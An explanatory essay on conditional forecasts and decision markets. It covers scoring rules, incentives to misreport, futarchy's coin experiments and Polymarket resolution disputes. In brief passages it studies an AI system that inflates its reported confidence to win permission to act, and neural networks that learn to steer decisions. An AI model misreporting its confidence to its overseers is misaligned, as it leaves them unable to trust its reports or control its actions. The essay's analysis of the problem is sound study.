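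Suppose that raising an old dam would include repairs, so that the risk is 0.1 if the owners go ahead and 0.5 if they don't. The owners distrust new construction and will approve it only if the stated risk is 0.05 or less. If the engineer honestly says 0.1, they leave the dam alone and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the engineer says 0.05, they raise it and the expected penalty is 0.05² + 0.09 = 0.0925. The engineer therefore does best by misstating the risk of raising the dam, even though that forecast is then scored.

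### Choosing at random

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders bet on how each option would turn out, and the organiser voids the markets for options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) uses a company choosing between solar and wind power to illustrate the problem. Market prices give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. A trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3.

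If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing, because the trader hasn't improved the wind price. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse choice, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar price. In a market, traders gain most by steering the decision towards the option whose price they have improved most.

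*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gave the first full solution in 2011. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every option a nonzero chance, and divides each score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. This is the same 1/P(X) weighting, but the decision maker knows the probabilities because they set them. The forecaster expects the same total score as if the decision maker could try every option and score them all.

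If the options have success chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and the lottery gives the one with the better forecast a 98 per cent chance of being chosen and the other 2 per cent, an honest forecaster expects a weighted penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Understating the first option's chance as 0.2 still steers the choice towards the second, but raises the expected penalty to 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275. Without the weights, the lottery would hardly help, because the expected penalty would be about 0.249 for honesty and 0.191 for lying.

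The 2 per cent option again needs a weight of 50, while the favoured option gets 1.02. If the unweighted payment for an option could reach $1,000, the organiser must be ready to pay $50,000. Reducing the option's chance to one in a million raises the possible bill to $1 billion. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no upper limit as the chance approaches zero. They also prove that a decision market cannot make honesty strictly best for every option if any option has no chance.

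The organiser could perhaps find the money, but the lottery would also have to be real. Giving the owners a 2 per cent chance of having to raise the dam would add 0.02 × (0.3 − 0.02) = 0.0056 to the probability of failure. If a failure would kill a thousand people, the lottery would add between five and six expected deaths for the sake of an honest forecast. Nobody would trigger a catastrophe's condition at random for that purpose, and forecasters know it. If they expect the owners to ignore an unlucky draw, they will again see no chance of the dangerous option being chosen. Chen and colleagues concede this problem even for a manager choosing between two software developers, where they call risking hiring the slower one "simply not credible behavior".

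The lottery is more practical for small, repeatable choices. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run such a market by trading securities. The expected payoffs are the same as in the scoring version, but the actual payoffs may be spread differently.

When a condition occurs many times, the reward for predictability can also be removed without a lottery. Boeken and colleagues estimate the unavoidable part of the penalty, q(1 − q), from repeated outcomes and subtract it. If owners raise ten similar dams and three fail, a forecast of 0.3 gets a penalty of (0.3 − 0.3)² − 0.3 × 0.7/9 = −0.023, and a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.337. On average the result is exactly (p − q)², so an easily predicted option no longer earns more than a hard one. But the method needs at least two outcomes under every condition it scores, and it gives no reason for honesty about a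 condition that never occurs.

### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

The decision maker can give the forecaster a stake in the decision's outcome instead of scoring accuracy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an option and receives shares in the decision maker's project, which pay in proportion to how well the project turns out for the decision maker. The expert then wants the decision maker to take the best option, even when its result is hard to predict.

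Suppose a raised dam is worth 100 to the owners if it stands and −400 if it fails, and leaving it alone is worth zero. An engineer who believes the risk of failure is 0.3 values raising the dam at 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so recommends against it. A critic who believes the risk is 0.01 values it at 95 and recommends it. The owners can also offer the expert shares at a range of prices to learn the expected value of whatever the expert recommends, since the expert will buy until the price exceeds that value.

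Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the owners cannot strictly reward honesty about anything else in the forecast of outcomes without making the recommendation unreliable. An engineer who thinks the dam has a 30 per cent chance of failing if raised and one who thinks the chance is 90 per cent will both advise against raising it, and both will receive the same payment. The method may help the owners decide well, but it gives them no way to compare the two warnings.

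Boeken and colleagues find that if the decision maker knows that the expected values of any two options differ by at least some amount, a bonus smaller than that amount can reward an accurate forecast for the recommended option without changing the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result is stricter because it allows for options that are nearly tied, where any bonus might change the recommendation. Neither arrangement rewards accuracy about the rejected option.

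Payment by results also requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes may change the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly. The second problem is serious when the outcome is a catastrophe. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer also require that nobody be able to profit by betting against the project, so a warner could not back a prediction of disaster by selling the project short.

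### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps the accuracy score but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster receives their own score for the option taken minus the average score of the others. If that option is hard to predict, everyone's score falls equally and the differences stay the same, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision towards an easier option.

In one version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. Suppose two forecasters both know that the chance of success is 0.5 for the first option and 0.25 for the second. If one says 0.2 for the first option and the other says 0.5, the decision maker still takes the first option. The dishonest forecaster's net score is −0.09 and the honest one's is 0.09. If both say 0.2, they tie, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Hudson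 proves that in every equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their report alone, the decision maker takes the best option and hears the truth about it. He also proves that any score that achieves this while treating outcomes alike must be zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss.

This avoids Othman and Sandholm's negative result on choosing the best option, but the forecasters usually have no strict incentive to be honest about the options not taken. Hudson notes that very large lies about those options cannot persist in equilibrium, and the dam example shows why. Suppose both forecasters know that the risk is 0.3 if the owners raise the dam and 0.02 if they don't, but one says the risk of raising it is 0.99. The other could say 0.01, which would persuade the owners to raise it, and expect to win by 0.69² − 0.29² = 0.39. To persuade them, the rival has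 to state a risk below 0.02, which is an error of more than 0.28. It therefore can't gain by doing this when the first forecaster exaggerates the risk from 0.3 to 0.55, an error of only 0.25. Larger exaggerations are discouraged only because a rival could gain by persuading the owners to take the more dangerous option.

Another version makes honesty strictly best for every option by having the decision maker always take an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. Hudson warns that even slight errors would then make the choice effectively random. When the forecasts concern a catastrophe, disagreement about the danger would also become a reason to go ahead.

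Randomising only among acceptable options is safer. Hudson shows that when forecasters compete, the decision maker can randomise over only the options that would be acceptable if the truth were known, and still strictly reward honest forecasts about them. The decision maker never has to risk a catastrophic option, but this method doesn't guarantee honest forecasts about catastrophic options.

These theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which isn't the case when a warner and a critic disagree. Suppose both put the risk of leaving a dam alone at 0.02, but the critic puts the risk of raising it at 0.01 and the warner puts it at 0.3. A decision maker who believes the most favourable forecast will raise the dam, while one who averages the forecasts will get 0.155 for raising it and leave it alone. Hudson proves that averaging also works with two forecasters, under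 a standard assumption about the decision maker's preferences, but again only when both know the true probabilities.

Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the decision, becoming more accurate about the action taken but less accurate across all eight. Zero-sum training prevented this manipulation and reduced it in networks that had already learned it. In some runs, Hudson made the competing forecasts differ by randomly switching off parts of the network, and the benefit remained. This is mildly encouraging about small disagreements, but the competing forecasts came from one model, whereas rival experts would have different evidence.

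### Do people exploit the incentive?

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested decision markets on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each of two urns held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. A computer was programmed to try to draw a black ball, but it had no information about what the urns held. The participants, who did know, traded for eight rounds in two markets, one on each urn. Before trading, they had to pass a test on the rules, which nearly half failed. When manipulation was worthwhile, it paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

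In the first experiment, each participant traded alone against an automated market maker under one of four rules.

| How the computer chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer drew from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Picked an urn at random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Favoured the higher price, with some randomness | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
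| Always followed the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

The researchers inferred manipulation by comparing prices with the known contents of the urns. When manipulation could be profitable, the combined price error in the two markets was about 33 points if the computer drew from both urns, and nearly 6 points larger under either price-based rule. When manipulation could not be profitable, the rules made no significant difference. So some people exploited the incentive, but this raised the share of misleading prices by only three or four percentage points. Ordinary error was a much larger problem, even among people who knew exactly what the urns held.

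In a second experiment, the researchers paired participants so that a rival could undo a manipulation. They assigned 92 people to the random rule and 94 to the rule that always followed the higher price. They found no significant difference and concluded that a second trader eliminated manipulation. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated effect on price error in rounds where manipulation could be profitable was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0. This result is compatible with an increase of up to about 9 points, which is larger than the effect in the first experiment.

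Teschner and colleagues also concluded that adding randomness made decisions worse without reducing manipulation. The 40.2 per cent error rate supports the claim about worse decisions for the rule they used. But as they describe the payments, the market for the chosen urn paid out normally and the other was void. This leaves out part of Chen and colleagues' repair, which also gives payments extra weight when the choice was unlikely. In theory, randomness without those weights leaves much of the incentive to lie in place, so the experiment does not show whether the full repair would work.

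The experiment also doesn't test the theorems, which concern what a forecaster can gain. It measured how often people with about fifteen minutes' experience noticed the opportunity to manipulate and took it. The researchers acknowledge that larger stakes could attract more skilled manipulators, and that a few such people could matter more than the average trader. They cite the American Civics Exchange, a market on political outcomes that awarded prizes according to prices at a monthly deadline. Traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, so the organisers switched to a random closing time.

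### When the forecaster cares about the decision

The participants had no reason to prefer one urn except for their trading profits. But someone warning about a dangerous dam usually cares what the owners do, and so does a contractor who wants to build. Teschner and colleagues report mixed evidence from other experiments in which traders had such outside interests. Some failed to distort prices, while others misled the people watching the market.

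Most of the repairs above assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a paper on granting autonomy to AI systems, treats the random repair as unavailable when the stake is intrinsic to the forecaster. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) instead proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. But Boutilier's model, as Chen and colleagues point out, assumes that the decision does not affect the event being forecast. That assumption does not hold for a dam, because raising the dam affects whether it fails.

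A decision maker can sometimes allow for a predictable lie. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies someone who is scored for accuracy but also wants approval, such as an AI system that reports its confidence before getting permission to act. Suppose a contractor reports a project's chance of success to its owners, who want to approve only projects with at least a 0.8 chance, and approval is worth 0.01 Brier points to the contractor. A contractor who believes 0.8 and claims 0.9 adds (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 to the expected penalty, which equals the value of approval. The owners can therefore require a report of at least 0.9. Contractors who believe the chance is above 0.8 will gain by reporting enough to be approved, and those who believe it is lower won't. This fails if approval is worth more than (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, because even if the owners required a report of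 1, some contractors who believe less than 0.8 would gain by claiming certainty.

The calculation also assumes that every report can be scored against an outcome, whether or not the owners approve the project. If a contractor wins approval by understating the risk, the owners build the dam and the contractor's report is eventually scored. But if a warner exaggerates the risk and persuades the owners to cancel, there is no outcome to score the warning against, so the adjusted bar cannot correct for the exaggeration.

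## Do conditional market prices show what would happen if the condition held?

A scoring rule cannot penalise a warner whose exaggeration stops the condition from occurring. In a market, anyone who thinks the stated risk is too high can bet against it, which moves the price long before anyone knows whether the owners will raise the dam. But the price estimates the probability of disaster in the cases where the condition occurs, which can differ from the effect of the condition. If the condition is unlikely, the price may not be a good estimate of either.

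### Building the price from ordinary contracts

In *Conditional Markets*, slides for a 2002 talk, Hanson considers a government that may move troops in a crisis that may end in war. An exchange can sell a pair of tickets for $1, one paying $1 if there is a war and the other paying $1 if there isn't. The exchange takes no risk because exactly one ticket will pay. It can also sell a set of four tickets for $1, one for each combination of troops moving or staying and war or no war.

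Suppose a ticket for "the troops move" costs 20 cents and a ticket for "the troops move and there is a war" costs 6 cents. Then P(war | move) is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. If "the troops stay and there is a war" costs 4 cents, P(war | stay) is 0.04/0.80 = 0.05. Hanson suggests that the government compare these two numbers before it decides.

A trader can use the same tickets to make de Finetti's called-off bet. To bet 30 cents on war if the troops move, the trader exchanges the money for 0.3 each of a "move" ticket and a "stay" ticket, then swaps the 0.3 "move" ticket for one whole "move and war" ticket, which is worth the same at current prices. If the troops stay, the trader gets the 30 cents back from the "stay" ticket. If they move, the trader gets $1 if there is a war and nothing if there isn't.

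### Conditional contracts on American elections

Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, studied such contracts from the 1996 US presidential election. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, opened them in February 1996, while the Republicans were still choosing an opponent for Bill Clinton. If Bob Dole became the nominee, one contract paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democratic share. If the party chose someone else, both became worthless.

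The two vote shares add up to 1, so the two contracts together paid $1 if Dole won the nomination. Their combined price was therefore the probability of his nomination, and dividing either contract's price by the combined price gave that party's expected vote share.

Between 4 February and 13 March, these prices put Dole an average of 5.2 percentage points behind Clinton and the other active Republicans an average of 0.9 points ahead of Clinton. Dole won the nomination and lost the election by 9.2 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that Republican voters could have used the prices to find a stronger candidate. The forecast for Dole was in the right direction, but nobody can check the forecasts for the other Republicans, because none of them was nominated. Those forecasts also came from a tiny market, in which traders exchanged fewer than 9,000 contracts, each paying at most $1.

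*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) gives prices from 29 January 2004 for similar Iowa contracts on that year's election. The Democrats were then choosing an opponent for George W. Bush.

| Democratic candidate | Implied vote share if nominated | Implied chance of nomination | Contract on Democratic share (cents) | Contract on Republican share (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Kerry | 50.1% | 68.6% | 34.4 | 34.2 |
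| John Edwards | 55.4% | 14.8% | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Howard Dean | 46.0% | 8.7% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Wesley Clark | 45.7% | 4.6% | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Kerry won the nomination and then received just under 49 per cent of the two-party vote, close to the market's forecast. The market's forecast that Edwards would receive 55.4 per cent if nominated was never tested.

The figures for unlikely nominees are also sensitive to small price changes, because they come from dividing by a small number. If the price of Clark's Democratic contract had been a fifth of a cent higher, his implied vote share would have been 47.9 per cent instead of 45.7. The same change would have moved Kerry's share by less than 0.2 points.

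In 2004 such markets were rare. The best-known users now are cryptocurrency organisations called DAOs, whose members govern a shared fund online. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. That figure is the amount of money the markets control, and is a poor guide to how much people trade in them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that these markets still need human reviewers, because someone proposing a project can push the price conditional on approval above the price conditional on rejection without creating matching value for token holders.

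Far more money goes into contracts that could be used to estimate conditional probabilities indirectly. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, puts trading on the American exchange Kalshi at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which about $68 billion involved parlays. A parlay pays only if several events all happen, so a two-part parlay is a bet on "X and Y". Dividing its price by the price of X gives P(Y|X), but small price errors again matter if X is unlikely. If X costs 5 cents and the parlay costs 1.5 cents, P(Y|X) is 0.30. If a trading fee or a stale quote adds half a cent to the parlay, the result rises to 0.40.

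### Why the condition tends to occur in unusual worlds

Even perfectly accurate prices for Kerry and Edwards would not have shown the Democrats whom to nominate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that Edwards might have had a chance of the nomination only if Southern Democrats became unusually energised, in which case the party would probably do well in the general election anyway. Or he might have overtaken Kerry only by proving to be an exceptional politician. He might also have dropped out if the party's prospects looked poor. Each possibility would raise the price of his contract without showing that nominating him would win votes.

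The effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the market's forecasts of 55.4 per cent for Edwards and 50.1 per cent for Kerry.

| | Southern Democrats energised (20% chance) | Not energised (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Edwards wins the nomination | 60% | 3.5% |
| Chance that Kerry wins the nomination | 30% | 78% |
| Vote share with Edwards as nominee | 57% | 48.3% |
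| Vote share with Kerry as nominee | 58% | 49.3% |

In this example, Kerry is the stronger candidate by one point in both situations. Edwards looks five points stronger because four fifths of his chance of being nominated comes from the situation that favours any Democrat. A party that followed the prices would nominate Edwards, the weaker candidate.

Hanson calls this decision selection bias when it arises because the people making a decision know something that traders do not. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the company's shares will be worth $100 if the executive stays and $90 if the executive goes. In the other, they will be worth $40 and $60. Traders can't tell which situation they are in, but the board can, and it chooses the higher value. The shares will therefore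 be worth $100 whenever the board keeps the executive and $60 whenever it doesn't, and the conditional prices will settle at those values. The prices appear to favour keeping the executive by $40. But someone who knows only what the traders know should prefer dismissal, because the shares would be worth $75 on average if the executive were always dismissed and $70 if the executive always stayed.

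Conditional warnings have the same problem. Governments often move troops because they have intelligence that war is coming, so P(war | move) could be six times P(war | stay) even if moving troops makes war less likely. Conditional prices can also understate a risk. If owners with private inspection reports raise only their sounder dams, the price of failure conditional on raising will be lower than the chance that the other dams would fail if raised.

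Adding contracts can sometimes help. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest a market on whatever drives the selection. In the invented election, a contract that also depended on Southern enthusiasm would show Kerry's one-point advantage. But they warn that many important traits of a candidate may be impossible to observe or to put in a contract that anyone would trade.

Sudden news can also help to separate cause from correlation. Berg and Rietz studied Colin Powell's announcement on 8 November 1995 that he would not run for president. Clinton's price rose sharply that day. From about four and a half months of prices, they estimated that Clinton had a 45 per cent chance of winning if Powell's name was certain not to go before the Republican convention, and 41 per cent if it was certain to. They call Powell a particularly strong candidate, but a difference of four percentage points is weak support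 for that. The jump on the day of the announcement is still better evidence of a causal effect than a gradual drift would be, because fewer other things change in a day.

### The two coins

Hanson's larger proposal, futarchy, is a form of government in which voters choose the goals and conditional market prices determine the policies. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight, who had been criticising the idea since 2022, argued that it has a fundamental flaw, because conditional prices reflect correlations, while choosing a policy requires knowing what it would cause. According to Dynomight, letting the prices determine the decision doesn't solve this, because the chance of a refund changes what a contract is worth.

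Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, and the organiser will flip it only if a contract on heads ends above 50 cents. Other traders may know more about the coin. If they push the price above 50 cents, heads is probably more likely than the trader thought. If they don't, the trader gets a refund. Bidding more than 40 cents can therefore make sense.

Dynomight then described two coins for which this effect would put the worse one ahead. Bolton Bailey, a user of Manifold, where people trade with play money, turned the thought experiment into a real market. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, reproduces the rules:

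- Coin A has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads.
- Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails. There is a 59 per cent chance that it is the always-heads kind.
- Twenty-four hours before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind coin B is.
- After the close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. Its contracts pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails. Traders in the other coin get their money back.

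Before the reveal, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads. But the Manifold newsletter post *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed the price of coin B up to about 90 per cent. Another user created more markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

The traders were being sensible. If coin B always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1 after the reveal, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get a refund. Someone who pays 90 cents therefore has a 59 per cent chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no chance of losing anything, for an expected profit of 5.9 cents.

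The price should be a little below $1, because the organiser might end up flipping the wrong coin if traders react badly to the reveal. If the chance of that is α, the fair price of coin B before the reveal is

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

The price is 96 cents if α is 5 per cent and 90 cents if α is about 14 per cent. It is a good estimate of P(heads | the organiser flips B), but a very bad estimate of the chance of heads if someone flipped B immediately, which is 59 per cent.

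So Dynomight was right about the price, although in this version the organiser could still use the market to make a good decision. By the time the market closes, everyone knows whether coin B always lands heads, so the organiser can flip B if it does and A otherwise. That gives an 84 per cent chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60). The early price would do harm only if somebody acted on it before learning what coin B is.

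Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the time the market closed and proposed another version in which they would not be. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, closes the market immediately if it is a 1, reveals what coin B is if it is a 2, and does nothing otherwise. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the reveal.

Suppose coin B has the higher price before the close or the reveal. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B without knowing whether it always lands heads. If the reveal comes first, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. The chance of flipping B is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the chance of flipping B and getting heads is 0.59. The fair price for B is therefore 0.59/0.795 = 74 cents, above the 60 cents for coin A. If the market closes without warning, the organiser will flip B, even though it is the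 worse coin.

With these numbers, that mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If the chance that B is the always-heads coin falls from 0.59 to 0.45, B's fair price is still 0.45/0.725 = 62 cents. If the market then closed suddenly, the organiser would give up a 60 per cent chance of heads for a 45 per cent chance.

In the thirty-number version, traders can have reason to bid coin B into the lead, because they can still get a refund if the organiser later reveals that B always lands tails. The 74-cent figure already assumes that B is in the lead. If no news were due, traders would stop bidding before B took the lead, because anyone who paid more than 59 cents for B and caused the organiser to flip it would expect to lose.

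### Hanson's answer

Hanson agrees that both versions produce biased prices and that basing decisions on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. The bias appears when someone decides using information that arrived after traders set the price. Hanson calls the flaw minor because he thinks it is avoidable, and he recommends letting insiders trade and announcing clearly when the decision will happen. He says he raised the problem in a talk in October 1999.

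If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would open a new market just before each possible decision time, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. A contract on B would then cover only an immediate flip, so its fair price would be 59 cents and coin A would rank higher. The market could also show that waiting is better than either flip, if there is time to wait for the reveal. This fixes Dynomight's second version. Changing only how the contracts pay out would not, for much the same reason that no ordinary score can strictly reward honesty about an option nobody takes.

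The Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* objects that the experiment is artificial because it needs exact knowledge of the odds, a scheduled reveal before the market ends, and a decision that depends only on the market's own prices. Real policies seldom have all three. The newsletter also compares the experiment to gerrymandering, a defect that republics have to guard against but that doesn't discredit them.

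But the bias doesn't depend on most of these features. Coin B would still have ranked first in the thirty-number version with any chance above about 43 per cent of always landing heads. The board in the chief executive example doesn't follow the market, yet the market's prices are still badly wrong. The bias arises because whoever makes the choice will learn something relevant first, which is common in real decisions.

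Suppose an inspection is due at one of the earlier dams that has an even chance of hidden cracks, and the owners will cancel the project if it finds any. The dam's risk of failing if raised is 0.3, but only 0.1 if it is sound. A market on "the dam fails if the owners raise it" should then trade at 10 cents, because everyone expects the owners to raise only a sound dam. If the owners took that price as proof that the inspection was unnecessary and raised the dam without it, the risk of failure would be 0.3, not 0.1.

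The newsletter also describes a more favourable experiment, in which Manifold's traders collectively played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles committed to a move, and traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors. Manifold played the move with the highest price at a set time, and the platform cancelled the bets on the other two. The traders won the match 4–3. The newsletter acknowledges that this isn't a meaningful test, since a player choosing at random would win half the time. The game also followed Hanson's advice, with a fixed decision time and no later source of information, so it could not show how often real decisions lack those features.

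Hanson and Dynomight agree on most of the arithmetic and differ mainly about how common the problem is. Hanson built the chief executive example as a worst case and reports that under many other assumptions the bias does not change which option looks better. His remedies seem workable for an organisation that can choose when to decide and tell traders what it knows, but they are less useful for judging warnings. A government with secret intelligence about a coming attack is unlikely to trade on it, and nobody can schedule when several rival companies will decide to build something dangerous. Prices just before a decision may be the least biased, but people usually want a warning much earlier.

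Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. He says this would improve the estimate for not making a change, but the estimate for making one, which is what a warning usually concerns, could remain biased.

### The cost of waiting for a refund

All of this assumes that traders will correct a wrong price, but they may have no reason to if the condition is unlikely. Suppose a savings account pays 4 per cent a year, a market pays no interest on stakes, and the condition has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. A conditional contract that settles in a year costs 50 cents, and a trader believes it is worth 80. The trader expects to gain 30 cents if the condition occurs and gets a refund if it doesn't, so the expected profit is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 cents. The same 50 cents would earn 2 cents in the savings account.

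The newsletter makes this objection with a weaker example. The prices and interest rate are the same, but the condition has a 50 per cent chance, and the question is about a war by 2030. The expected profit is then 15 cents on a stake of 50 cents, or 30 per cent. Savings at 4 per cent would earn only 22 per cent in five years, so a patient trader should correct that price. The objection becomes strong when the condition's chance is closer to 5 per cent.

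In the one-year example, someone who believes the probability is q should buy at price p only if 0.05(q − p) > 0.04p, that is, if q > 1.8p. A seller has to set aside 1 − p to cover a possible payout, and should sell only if 0.05(p − q) > 0.04(1 − p). At a price of 50 cents, buying is worthwhile only for people who believe the probability is above 0.90, and selling only for those who believe it is below 0.10, so the price gives very little information about the probability.

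A low price that is still too high is even harder to correct. Someone certain that the disaster can't happen would do better to leave their money in the bank than to sell at less than 44 cents. If the condition is unlikely, the market could therefore price a nonexistent danger at 40 per cent for a year.

The warner and the critic of the dam might not be able to trade. On the same assumptions, the warner, who puts the probability at 0.3, will pay at most 17 cents, and the critic, who puts it at 0.01, will not sell for less than 45. Together they would have to lock up a dollar that could have earned 4 cents, but their combined expected gain from betting is only 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.01) = 1.45 cents. With that much disagreement, a bet makes sense for both only if the condition has at least a 14 per cent chance of occurring.

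Paying interest on stakes would remove this cost, if the platform could afford it. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes replacing called-off bets with four linked contracts, much like Hanson's original tickets. A trader could then bet on "X and Y". If X has a 5 per cent chance and Y given X costs 50 cents, the ticket costs only 2.5 cents. But the trader loses that stake if X doesn't occur, so the bet is no longer only about the conditional. Somebody else must hold the ticket that pays if X doesn't occur. To earn 4 per cent on a ticket with a 95 per cent chance of paying $1, that person would offer only about 91 cents, leaving the X ticket at 9 cents instead of 5. The cost of capital would therefore make X look almost twice as likely as it is.

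Catastrophes also make prices harder to interpret because, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz note, prices can differ from probabilities when an event is linked to how much traders value extra money. If a trader expects a dollar to be twice as useful after a disaster and puts the risk at 0.3, a contract that pays a dollar if it happens is worth up to 46 cents to them. The trader is partly buying insurance, so an observer who reads the price as a probability will think the danger is greater than the trader does.

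A ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless even if it wins, because nobody is left to collect or spend the money. Even someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent has no financial reason to buy it, while sellers keep their money in every future in which money still matters. The price should therefore be close to zero whatever people believe, so a low price is not evidence of safety.

The warner could instead take the money now and repay it with a premium if humanity survives. This gives the warner something to spend, but we can learn very little from the premium. If the condition has a 5 per cent chance of occurring in the next year, and extinction would then follow with a probability of 30 per cent, the total risk is 1.5 per cent. The warner should be willing to repay about 1.5 per cent more than on an ordinary loan, but a lender's doubts about being repaid could easily hide that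 difference.

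## Who decides whether a disputed condition was met?

Someone has to decide whether the condition occurred before a conditional bet can be settled or a conditional forecast scored. This is easy for a coin flip or a party's nomination, but harder if the owners raise the dam and build a small spillway, because someone must then judge whether the spillway was adequate. By the time anyone rules on that, the warner and the critic may both know which ruling would suit them.

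### How platforms make a ruling

The simplest arrangement is to let the question's author decide, as Manifold does. If the author disappears, moderators can step in. They void the question unless three of them agree, according to a comment under the Manifold post *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* The exchange Kalshi has its own staff decide, a "markets team" that includes lawyers, former traders and market experts, according to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026).

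A question can also name in advance the source that will settle it. This leaves less to judgement, but lets whoever controls the source decide the outcome. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a contract on the end of a US government shutdown that relied on a federal website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't show the change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Another contract relied on an online map of territorial control in Ukraine, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.

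Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based exchange, sends disputed questions to a vote run by a separate project called UMA. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, usually $750 according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it within a set time, which can be as short as two hours. A challenger must post an equal bond. If the dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's crypto token decide it by secret ballot. Those who stake more tokens have more weight, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a vote takes 48 to 96 hours.

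Disputes are rare but can involve a lot of money. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found 558 disputed questions among about 140,600 on Polymarket by October 2025. That is 0.4 per cent of the questions, but traders had exchanged $972 million on them. Liu and colleagues report that 54 per cent of 3,323 UMA votes before June 2026 ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the question could be answered. Of the rest, 25 per cent of all votes ended in Yes, 19 per cent in No and 2 per cent in "unknown".

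Older financial markets have the same problem. A credit default swap pays out if a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. Hall notes that critics accuse these committees of opacity, conflicts of interest and inconsistency, which are also the usual complaints about UMA.

### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

One Polymarket contract was to pay out if someone photographed or filmed Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Zelensky usually wore military clothing, even on formal occasions. On 24 June he came to a NATO summit in a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers that seemed to match the jacket. The BBC called the outfit a black suit, and Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) reports that an official Polymarket account also said he was wearing one.

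Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the contract depended on what credible media reported, and that the media had reported a suit. Their opponents pointed to the jacket's unusual cut and the missing tie. They also had a precedent, because UMA had decided that a similar outfit Zelensky wore in May was not a suit (DL News, *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*).

The token holders voted three times, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results. In the first two votes, on challenges made on 25 and 30 June, about 93 and 94 per cent of the voting power went to "no suit yet". In the third, after the period had ended, 93 per cent went to No, 5 per cent to Yes, and 0.02 per cent to declaring the answer unknown and splitting the money equally. Polymarket settled the contract at No on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

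The 93 per cent majority is weak evidence that a similar share of informed people would have looked at the photographs and seen no suit. Voters are penalised for being in the minority, which gives them a reason to choose whatever they expect others to choose, and they knew what to expect from the ruling on the May outfit.

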